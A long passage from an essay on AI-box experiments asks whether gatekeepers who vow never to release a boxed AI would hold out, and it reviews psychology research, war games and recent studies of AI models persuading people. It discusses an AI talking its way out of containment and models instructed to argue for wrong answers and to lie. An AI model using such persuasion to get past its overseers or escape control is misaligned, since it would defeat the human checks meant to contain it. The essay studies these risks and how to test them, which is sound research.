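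Whether people choose to take an oath also seems to matter. Kingsuwankul (2025), in *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?*, found that a compulsory oath reduced lying when group members' earnings were independent, but had only a marginal effect when their earnings were linked. Voluntary oaths worked better in both cases. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, studied people who had a strategic reason to mislead another player. An oath greatly increased truth-telling, and those who broke it mostly gave ambiguous answers rather than outright lies.

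An oath to answer truthfully would make a gatekeeper more sincere but would not improve self-knowledge. It might lead a curious volunteer to admit that he mainly wants to see the AI player's methods, but it would not change the answer of a volunteer like Datawitch, who honestly believed that losing was impossible. Someone under oath might also say "I can't imagine releasing it" instead of "I will refuse", which is the kind of ambiguity the last of these experiments would lead us to expect. An oath to *refuse* would be a promise about future conduct, and none of these experiments tested whether people keep such a promise through hours of argument.

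Researchers have also told people that their answers may have consequences, such as influencing whether a policy goes ahead. Penn and Hu found in their 2018 review that this also reduces the bias, but there is less evidence for it than for warnings. Only 17 of the comparisons Atozou and colleagues collected included an explicit question about consequences, while 79 used a warning.

Consequences are hard to use in AI-box tests because they can push a gatekeeper either way. A gatekeeper who hears that his result will influence the debate about AI safety may take the task more seriously and resist harder, or he may decide that a reported release would do more good. Several readers suspected the second motive in Yudkowsky's games. This is less of a problem in a survey about a new park, because people who want the park and people who don't both have a reason to answer honestly.

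### Smokers who staked their own money

A commitment contract gives people something to lose if they don't do what they said they would, whereas oaths and warnings only change what they say. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a savings account called CARES. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity.

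Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. The researchers chose at random who would receive it, so they could compare everyone who got the offer with a control group without assuming that people who sign contracts resemble people who don't. Smokers who got the offer, including the 89% who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, after the contract had ended. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers such contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

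The three-point effect is small across the whole group but large among those who signed. Of 1,000 smokers offered the contract, 110 would sign, and about 30 more would pass the test than without the offer. If the offer helped only those who signed, roughly 27% of them quit because of the contract.

The low uptake suggests that asking for deposits would drastically shrink the pool of gatekeepers. In the earlier invented example, 700 of 1,600 volunteers agreed to a deposit, but at the smokers' rate of 11%, only 176 would. The low uptake doesn't show that the other smokers were insincere about wanting to stop, because some had probably never wanted to and others may have lacked the money or distrusted the scheme.

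The contract evidently helped some people quit, which supports the idea that a deposit can strengthen a gatekeeper's resolve as well as reveal it. But a smoker can give in to one cigarette in the second month and still pass the test in the sixth, whereas a gatekeeper who gives in once has released the AI. The smoker also has no opponent who studies his reasons for quitting and argues against each one. And many smokers have tried to quit before, so they have some idea of how they respond to temptation. A first-time gatekeeper has no such experience, so his willingness to risk a deposit is weaker evidence that he will hold out.

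## Experiments and role-play on resisting pressure

Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own responses to pressures they have never faced. They typically describe a difficult situation to one group, ask what each person would do, and then put a different group in that situation.

### Forecasts of one's own resistance

The best-known failure of this kind comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment at Yale University in the early 1960s. Volunteers thought they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram also described the procedure to 110 people who had not taken part, 39 of them psychiatrists, and asked when they would stop. All of them expected to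 stop before the end. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

That famous version makes people look more obedient than the whole series does. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. Obedience depended partly on how close participants were to the learner and whether other people pressed them to disobey. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology, cites historical research suggesting that Milgram kept adjusting his procedure until it produced high rates of obedience. Even so, the forecasts were badly wrong, because none of the 110 expected to obey to the end.

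Later experiments with milder procedures have supported the basic finding. According to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, Jerry Burger used lower voltages and careful screening in 2006 and found obedience "only slightly lower". In a Polish experiment, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, some participants expected to change places with the learner and receive shocks for their own mistakes. Nearly all participants obeyed whether or not they expected this, though each group had only 20 people.

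Knowing about Milgram's results doesn't seem to make people less confident that they would resist. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, showed 564 Poles a video that explained the procedure but not the results. They then asked the viewers to name the last switch an average person would press and the last they would press themselves. The 89 viewers who already knew of the experiment put the average person at 203 volts, compared with 161 volts among the rest. But they put themselves at 111 volts, which was not significantly different from the 94 volts the rest gave for themselves. They applied what they knew to other people but not to themselves, and McFadzean may have done the same after hearing about Russell's game.

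A gatekeeper has some advantages over Milgram's participants. He knows exactly which act he has to refuse, whereas they raised the shock 15 volts at a time and never reached an obvious place to stop. He has also resolved in advance to refuse, which they had not. On the other hand, Milgram's experimenter had only a few scripted phrases for urging people on, while an AI player can say almost anything.

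People may also predict the wrong emotion. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% said they would walk out or confront him rudely. Woodzicka and LaFrance then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women for it, asking a random half the same three questions. All 25 answered every question, and none walked out or told the interviewer off. Nine asked him why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until he invited questions at the end.

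With only 25 women, the true rate of refusal could be as high as about 14%, but that is still far below 68%. Woodzicka and LaFrance also cite an earlier laboratory study, by Swim and Hyers, in which 45% of the women who thought of confronting someone over sexism said nothing publicly. Stakes may explain part of the gap in the interviews, since the applicants wanted a job and the women who imagined the interview had nothing to lose by refusing. Emotions may also have contributed. Of the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% to be afraid, while 16% of those who went through it reported anger and 40% reported fear. The more afraid the applicants were, the less likely they were to object. A gatekeeper who cannot imagine releasing the AI may likewise be picturing how he would judge an argument when calm, rather than how he would feel after three hours of conversation.

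Overconfidence can also lead people to take on more temptation than they can handle. *The restraint bias* (Nordgren et al., 2009) reports four studies of people's tendency to overestimate their control over impulses such as hunger and craving. *Step away from the cookie jar!* (Jarrett, 2009) describes one in which students chose a snack bar and could earn $4 by bringing it back uneaten a week later. Students who had just eaten rated their self-control more highly than hungry students did. They were more likely to pick one of their favourite bars, and more likely to eat it.

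In another of the studies, student smokers took a bogus test of impulse control and then tried to watch a film without smoking. They could earn more by making the task harder for themselves. Those told they had high self-control tended to watch while holding a cigarette, and Scientific American reports that they gave in three times as often as those told they had low self-control. Because the researchers had made up the test results, real differences in willpower are unlikely to explain the gap. The last study followed 55 people who had recently quit smoking. Those with an inflated view of their self-control made less effort to avoid temptation and were more likely to have relapsed four months later. All four studies come from a single team, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

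A confident gatekeeper may similarly expose himself to pressure by staying in the conversation after he is free to leave, as both Tuxedage's anonymous gatekeeper and McFadzean did.

### Moral choices on paper and in the laboratory

In all these studies people were less firm in practice than they had expected to be. Experiments on moral choices are less consistent.

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave each volunteer £20 and 20 opportunities to spend up to £1 on weakening or stopping a painful shock to another person. Volunteers could keep whatever they didn't spend, and a random draw would multiply it by up to ten. Of 26 people who only read about this choice, 7% said they would keep any of the money, and the average amount was £1.53. All 20 people who believed the choice was real kept some, with an average of £12.52. When FeldmanHall and colleagues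 described both versions to 88 other people, 74% expected those facing the real choice to keep less than those who only read about it.

Some of the gap may have come from how the question was framed. The readers made one decision about the whole £20, while the others made 20 small decisions and could compromise on each. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore made the imaginary version more lifelike in stages. In the final stage, 15 people met the person who would supposedly receive the shocks, felt a mild shock themselves and went through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people who thought everything was real. This suggests that a sufficiently concrete role-play can sometimes stand in for real stakes. But with groups of 15 and 20, the researchers could easily have missed a true difference of £3.

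Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, created a real version of the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Students saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The researchers told them that a very painful shock would reach the five mice after 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The researchers did not actually shock any mice. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the 83 who only read about the situation said they would.

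In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford describe an earlier experiment in which they found the opposite gap. Participants could save five Ugandan orphans from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead, and they were less willing to do so in reality than in the hypothetical version. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that the children were on another continent, would feel the effect only weeks later, and would not have had the extra meals at all without the experiment.

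| Experiment | Behaviour measured | Imagined version | Real version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodzicka and LaFrance | Refused at least one harassing question | 68% | 0% |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Average kept from £20 at another person's expense | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Bostyn and colleagues | Redirected a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Colman and colleagues, British participants | Made one child lose a meal to save five | 91% | 80% |
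| Colman and colleagues, Chinese participants | Made one child lose a meal to save five | 73% | 49% |

People were more willing to harm someone when the situation was real than when it was imagined in the experiments with shocks, but less willing in the one with meals, so no single correction would turn the imagined figures into the real ones. A gatekeeper who releases the AI also has to act, and these results do not show whether he would find that easier or harder if the AI were real.

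A group's average can shift even if each person's answer still helps predict what that person will do. In the mouse experiment, students' answers to ten imaginary dilemmas did not significantly predict whether they pressed the real button. Bostyn and Roets later accepted that the study was too small to show that the answers predicted real choices less well than imaginary ones. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a larger test, with 794 participants and real electric shocks to human volunteers. In that test, answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted behaviour, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

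The participants in that experiment faced the same choice twice, and about a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain more fairly. A person's past choice may therefore be a poor guide to their next one, even when the situation looks the same. SoundLogic had won every game he played as a gatekeeper before he released Tuxedage's AI.

### Demand characteristics and belief

The students in the mouse experiment were on average 55% sure that no shock would follow. Excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results, but Colman and colleagues asked whether the students had really been deceived or the experimenters had wrongly assumed so.

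The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that such doubts matter because people in an experiment try to work out its purpose and usually want to help. They therefore respond to its "demand characteristics", the cues that suggest its purpose, as well as to the conditions under study. Orne once looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, and gave volunteers 2,000 sheets of random numbers to add up. They were still adding after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. Volunteers carried on for hours even when they had to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and many assumed it was a test of endurance.

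A gatekeeper's instructions are to keep the AI in, but he may also gather that the organiser set up the test hoping to see a release. If he wants to be helpful, he could satisfy either expectation without realising it.

Orne thought that Milgram's participants had also received a hint that nobody was in danger, because the experimenter stayed calm while a man appeared to be suffering in the next room. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought the shocks probably were.

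*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) revisits an unpublished analysis of participants' beliefs and behavior by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.5% of the time. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* adds that most obedient participants justified continuing by saying in the recordings that the learner was not really being harmed.

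But these participants had a reason to exaggerate their doubts. Someone who has just apparently given a screaming man 450 volts would probably prefer to say he had seen through the trick. Believing the shocks were real may have made people less likely to obey, obeying may have changed what they later said they had believed, or both. If belief did restrain them, AI-box tests probably overstate how readily the same people would free a real AI, because every gatekeeper knows the danger is imaginary.

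People can react to a situation even when they know it is unreal. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman whom all 34 participants knew to be unreal. As *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* recounts, 23 participants could see and hear her protests throughout, and six of them stopped early. The other 11 saw her only at the start and then communicated with her by text, and none stopped early. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. But participants who saw and heard her also showed physical signs of stress, as if she were real.

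In Slater and colleagues' experiment, the vivid character was the one who would suffer if the participant gave in to the experimenter. In an AI-box test, the vivid character is the AI, which talks to the gatekeeper for hours, while the people it might kill never appear. The gatekeeper may therefore respond to the AI almost as if it were a person but feel very little fear of what it would do.

Role-play can nevertheless reproduce some real patterns of behaviour. *Shock Treatment* reports a study in which 14 professional actors developed characters and then, in character, took part in restaged versions of Milgram's experiment without knowing what was coming. They tended to go further in the versions where Milgram's participants had gone further. The comparison is with another experiment, though, not with people giving real shocks, and the actors had not promised beforehand to refuse.

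### Crisis war games

Governments have long used role-play to study decisions that nobody could stage for real. In a crisis war game, officials, officers or students play national leaders and decide how to respond to an invented emergency. They may worry about looking foolish in front of colleagues, but a bad decision causes no real disaster. Like gatekeepers, they face enormous stakes within the role and modest ones outside it.

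Schelling, the theorist of binding promises, also helped to run such games for American officials. He pointed out that no one, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. In a game, an opponent can think of them. This is a good answer to a gatekeeper who says he cannot imagine being persuaded, and it is close to Yudkowsky's reason for playing. But it only supports using games to discover what could happen, not to estimate how often it would.

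Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, likewise saw games as better for studying how people make decisions than for calculating outcomes. A game's result depends on how particular people respond to each other's choices, so no two games are the same. It is similarly hard to generalise from one gatekeeper's decision to release the AI in a single test.

Some researchers have tried to overcome this problem by running a game many times and changing one feature. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer put 580 players through a fictional crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon against its enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much and planned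 more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

Players in both versions of a game know that the crisis is invented, so the difference in escalation between the versions is more trustworthy than the rate in either. If this knowledge makes every team a little more reckless, comparing the versions largely cancels out the effect, unless it is stronger in one of them. Fitzgerald had this worry about hypothetical payments. The volunteer AI-box games do not include such a comparison.

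### Two opposite errors

A gatekeeper is likely to overestimate his own firmness, so his stated commitment makes him look like a safer guard than he is. He makes it while calm, may mispredict how he will feel under pressure, and tends to assume that what he knows about other people doesn't apply to him. But he is also likely to behave differently in role-play because nothing real is at stake. If he resembles the participants in Milgram's experiment who doubted that the shocks were real, he will give in more easily than he would if lives depended on him, and releasing the AI in the test will understate his reliability.

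Suppose a gatekeeper puts his chance of releasing the AI at 1%. His true chance is 30% in a game, and would be 10% with a real AI that was equally persuasive. His forecast is then a tenth of the chance with a real AI, and the game's rate is three times that chance. Of the 29 percentage points between his forecast and the game's rate, 20 exist only because the game isn't real, so an observer who blamed the whole gap on overconfidence would be mistaken.

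But as Shulman pointed out, the AI's promises are imaginary too, and a gatekeeper may turn them down as easily as FeldmanHall's readers gave up their imaginary money. If a gatekeeper had a 50% chance of releasing a real AI, both his forecast and his behaviour in the game would make him look less likely to release it than he really is.

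## Trials in which a real AI persuades people with something to lose

No published AI-box test appears to have put a current AI model up against human gatekeepers with something to lose. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which AI models talked people into giving away money, answering a paid quiz wrongly or changing an opinion, but none of these people was guarding anything or had promised to refuse.

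The experiments are relevant to Finney's assumption that a superintelligence would be far more persuasive than a human playing the AI, because several of them compare current models with people.

### Persuading people to give up money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours studying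 their old conversations and what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4 points.

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54, so it could fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation, versus about 12 when restricted. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The person playing the AI in a volunteer game also typed at human speed, so those games may understate what a current model could do over the same text channel. But facts about public policy may persuade people better than facts about an invented world, especially if the gatekeeper is free to ignore that world.

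The fourth experiment used money because people lose nothing by changing an opinion. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

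This is good evidence that an AI can talk people into giving up money, but Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low. Most people also approve of giving to charity, whereas a gatekeeper who releases the AI breaks a commitment. The donors had rated their willingness to give beforehand but hadn't said that nothing could persuade them. When the researchers offered them a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect, but a gatekeeper who had been persuaded would already have released the AI by then.

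A study with a larger sum found no effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked more than 400 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Among people who received advice, the preference they stated before the conversation strongly predicted their final choice.

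But the AI in this study was an adviser that had not been told to persuade anyone. In 87% of its conversations, it endorsed what the person meant to do. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, yet the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37. The study therefore shows that people tend to stick to a stated intention when nobody argues against it, a much easier test than a gatekeeper faces.

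Participants also rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human advice, though neither changed the average donation. How persuasive people find a conversation may be a poor guide to its effect on them. The same caution applies to gatekeepers such as Alexei, who refused to release the AI and then reported nearly giving in.

### Rewards for choosing well

In other experiments, people earned money for making a good choice, so bad advice could cost them money. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and rewarded correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders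 earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| Share of correct answers | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude lowered quiz takers' scores by about 15 percentage points when it argued for the wrong answer, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did. It argued for each side about half the time, so its partners got around 69% right overall. They would have done just as well by ignoring it, but they didn't ignore it, despite the reward.

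A quiz taker could ignore the other side, much as a gatekeeper can type "no" to everything. But the quiz taker had a reason to listen, because any given argument might have been true and worth money, whereas a gatekeeper is paid to refuse however good the argument is. The quiz therefore shows that a reward for accuracy doesn't protect people well against a skilled liar, but it doesn't show whether a reward for refusal would.

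*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a role-played test. In its second experiment, each target played someone with assigned values, such as liking the safety of AI models and disliking the speed of their development. The target chose one of three policy proposals, chatted with a persuader who wanted a different one, and chose again. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded in 51% of games when it had to find out the target's values and knowledge, and in 66% when the researchers supplied them. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% and 35% of games under those two conditions, respectively. Only the gap between 66% and 35% was statistically significant.

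Targets could earn a $1 bonus for making the best choice, but the bonus did not reward them for standing firm. The researchers designed the games so that a fully informed target would prefer a third proposal, which was neither the target's first choice nor the persuader's. Targets' bonuses averaged 9 cents, compared with 55 cents for persuaders. The instructions also told targets to listen to the other player, which is nearly the opposite of what a gatekeeper is told.

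In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, and the results suggest that role-play did not make people easier to persuade. With both conditions combined, o3 succeeded in 58% of games against role-players and 66% against people acting on their own values. Human persuaders succeeded in 35% and 45%. The gaps between the two experiments are small enough to be chance, and different people took part in each. Moore and colleagues also had to discard about half of the completed role-play games because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values. They discarded an even larger share when people used their own values, so the likely cause is confusion about the task rather than indifference to the role.

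The first experiment suggests that a model can persuade people without understanding them well. Its target was a program that changed its choice only in response to relevant information. When o3 had to find out the program's preferences and what information it had, it succeeded in just 6% of games, while human persuaders succeeded in 29%. Yet o3 did at least as well as humans against human targets, often giving them a lot of information after asking them very little. Revealing nothing about himself may therefore protect a gatekeeper less than he thinks.

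Unlike these three experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) varied the stakes. It found that people asked an AI for advice less often and answered more accurately when money depended on the answer. Money did not fully restore the willingness to admit ignorance that people showed without AI. Part of the benefit may have come from consulting the AI less, which a gatekeeper can't do because he has to keep talking to it.

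### Positions stated in advance

The most detailed evidence on how far a prior statement can be relied on comes from an experiment with no money at stake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" and answered them again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

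In the third experiment, the hardest for the AI, it always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which participants had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Some participants had just had four conversations in which the AI was wrong every time. It still talked 48% of them out of their correct answer if they had received no feedback, and 21% if they had seen the right answer after each conversation. Other participants received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. After four wrong hints, a fifth hint changed 16% of answers without feedback and 6% with it, so the conversation itself accounted for much of the AI's persuasive effect.

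People who said they were more confident were harder to persuade, but the AI still usually changed their minds. A statistical model fitted to the results of all four experiments predicts that an AI would talk someone out of a correct answer 82% of the time if the person had been 50% confident, and 60% of the time if the person had been 90% confident.

A gatekeeper's statement may similarly distinguish firmer people from weaker ones while greatly exaggerating how firm they are. But the figures can't be applied to gatekeepers, who have resolved to refuse whatever they hear. Someone who changes an answer about physics after hearing an explanation is behaving reasonably, even if the explanation turns out to be false. Jones and colleagues also point out that their participants earned nothing for being right, which may have made them less careful.

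People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were more accurate at first but no better at resisting the AI, which is a reason to doubt gatekeepers who feel safe because they know a lot about AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

People also changed their political opinions fairly often. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Most of the AI's effect had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

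### Whether people learn to resist

A long conversation might wear a gatekeeper down or teach him to distrust the AI. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, people grew more resistant. Claude began about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, almost entirely when it was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 61% of the time afterward, down from 73%. When the persuader was human, the same experience made no difference to later answers.

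Jones and colleagues found this kind of learning only when participants saw the correct answers. In their first experiment, which gave this feedback, the success rate of a consistently wrong AI fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, people often rejected a false claim but trusted the AI as much as before on the next question. Even participants who knew the AI kept getting things wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading them.

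A gatekeeper gets very little feedback, because the AI player supplies the results of any check he runs. But he knows from the start that the AI player is trying to get out.

The table compares his position with that of the people in these experiments.

| | Money lost by yielding | Position stated first | Knew the other side wanted to persuade | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper under Yudkowsky's rules | The handicap | A commitment to refuse | Yes | Unknown |
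| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | None | An opinion | Could infer it | Effect mostly faded within months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Up to £1 | A rating of willingness to give | Could infer it | No effect on a later bonus |
| Maier and colleagues | Up to £97, for a lottery winner | A non-binding preference | The AI had no such instructions | One conversation only |
| Liu and colleagues | The reward, if the answer was wrong | None | Knew it might be unhelpful | Resistance to the AI grew |
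| Moore and colleagues, role-play | No reward for refusing, $1 for the best choice | A first choice | Told to listen to the other player | Not reported |
| Jones and colleagues | None | An answer and a confidence rating | Knew only that it might be wrong | Resistance grew only with feedback |

Only the gatekeeper both promised to refuse and stands to gain by refusing. Each should make him harder to persuade, so the success rates in these experiments probably overstate how often the same models would win an AI-box test. But the conversations were short, averaging little more than a minute in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, while a gatekeeper must talk for hours. The models are also older than the best ones now available. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

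### People who acted outside any game

In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether the conversational language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, he began to suspect that LaMDA was sentient while talking with it. He became convinced and went public with his claim. Google suspended him and dismissed him that summer.

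Lemoine was not playing a character, so a wish to make a better story can't explain what he did. He also had far more to lose than a $20 handicap, which suggests that he was strongly persuaded, though he may not have expected to lose his job. *Artificial Influence* describes the persuasion as inadvertent, so a model may not need instructions to persuade someone.

But Lemoine's task was to look for discriminatory language, not to keep an AI contained, and he had not declared beforehand that nothing could convince him. Telling the public that a chatbot is sentient is also a much smaller step than releasing an AI that might kill people. His case shows that the prospect of real consequences doesn't always stop someone from taking an AI's side, but it doesn't show that he would have released an AI he had promised to contain.

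Users have since tried to preserve a model too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying customers. This is weaker evidence than Lemoine's case because these users had almost nothing to lose by complaining, and many simply wanted a product they liked.

Cases like these can show that a reaction is possible, but not how common it is. An engineer who talks to a model and remains unmoved doesn't make the news, and nobody has published a count of the people who had conversations like Lemoine's and did nothing. Even a rare reaction could matter if many people had the power to release an AI. Suppose 1,000 employees had that power, and each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of using it. The chance that at least one would release the AI is about 63%, yet an AI-box test with any one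 of them would almost certainly end in a refusal.

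## How to set the stakes and judge the result

Before choosing the stakes, an organiser has to decide which claim to test. People have used AI-box tests to argue about at least three claims, and each needs different gatekeepers.

To test the claim that a particular person cannot be persuaded, that person has to play the gatekeeper, preferably several times and against several AI players. One genuine release disproves the claim. The money at stake should be just large enough to outweigh curiosity. If the gatekeeper would lose $5,000 by releasing the AI, he may refuse only to keep the money, even though he claimed he wouldn't need such a reason.

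Yudkowsky claimed that people who say they would refuse to release the AI can be persuaded to release it. A test of this claim needs gatekeepers who sincerely believe they would refuse, but they don't have to be typical of other people, and a single clear case is enough to support it. Releasing the AI should be expensive for the gatekeeper, so that boredom or a wish to publicise the danger of AI can't easily explain the decision.

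"A trained guard would hold" is a claim about trained guards as a group, so volunteers from a forum can't settle it. The organiser needs a random sample of people with that training, working under the procedures they would really follow and with something to lose by either mistake. Some people who follow these games have suggested training gatekeepers by having them play the AI several times. An organiser could test this by comparing gatekeepers trained this way with untrained ones.

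### What each kind of stake rewards

| Stake | What it rewards | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for refusing | Refusing, however good the AI's case is | Attracts people who want the prize and plan to ignore the AI |
| Deposit lost on release | Refusing, however good the AI's case is | Turns away people who are short of cash or doubt themselves |
| Fee owed regardless | Neither outcome | Selects people who are rich and curious |
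| Reputation | Whichever outcome the gatekeeper's audience admires | Varies between gatekeepers, and nobody can measure it |
| Two-sided payoff | Judging correctly whether the AI is safe | Tests judgement more than resolve |

With either a $500 prize or a $500 deposit, the gatekeeper ends up $500 better off by refusing than by releasing the AI. The two attract different volunteers, though, and the prize is fairer to people without savings. Yudkowsky also suggested an even bet as a more severe handicap for the AI player. With a $20 bet, the gatekeeper gains $20 by refusing and loses $20 by releasing the AI, a difference of $40.

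It also matters who receives a lost deposit. When Alexei first challenged Tuxedage, he offered $300 to the AI player and another $300 to a charity of the AI player's choice if he released the AI. A gatekeeper who approves of the charity minds the loss less, and one who likes the AI player may not mind paying him. The money should go somewhere neither player cares about, such as the organiser's research budget.

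Reputation is the hardest stake to control. A gatekeeper whose name is public may fear looking weak, or may hope that friends worried about AI will applaud them for letting the AI out. Anonymity removes most of this stake, as it did for the gatekeeper who played Tuxedage.

### Paying the gatekeeper to be right

If a prize or deposit only rewards the gatekeeper for keeping the AI contained, the gatekeeper can succeed by ignoring the conversation. A real guard might not have that option, because keeping a safe and useful AI locked up could also be a serious mistake. A two-sided payoff recreates this risk by penalizing the gatekeeper for a wrong refusal as well as a wrong release.

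The organiser then needs to settle whether the AI is safe, so that the gatekeeper's decision can be right or wrong. Before the game, he could draw a card that makes the AI safe or unsafe and show it only to the AI player, who would earn the same bonus for a release in either case. The gatekeeper also needs some honest evidence. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player supplies the results of any checks on the AI, so the organiser would have to supply them instead.

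Suppose the gatekeeper gains $100 for a right decision and loses $100 for a wrong one. If he thinks the AI is safe with probability p, then on average

value of releasing = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

value of refusing = 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

Releasing is worth more when p is above 50%, so he should release the AI only if it is more likely safe than not. Now raise the loss for a wrong release to $900. Refusing is worth the same as before, but

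value of releasing = 100p − 900(1 − p) = 1,000p − 900

The two values are equal when 1,200p = 1,000, so he should now release the AI only if he is more than about 83% sure it is safe.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), a paper on automated classification, gives the general rule that the threshold is the cost of wrongly saying yes divided by the sum of the costs of both errors. Each cost is the difference in payoff between the right decision and the wrong one. If the AI is unsafe, the right decision gains $100 and the wrong one loses $900, so the cost is $1,000. If the AI is safe, the cost is $200. The threshold is therefore 1,000/1,200, which is again 83%.

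Suppose half the AIs in a game are safe, and that safe AIs pass a certain check 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time. An AI that passes once is 75% likely to be safe, so the gatekeeper should release it under the equal payoffs but not with $900 at risk. If it passes a second, independent check with the same pass rates, it is 90% likely to be safe, and he should release it under either set of payoffs.

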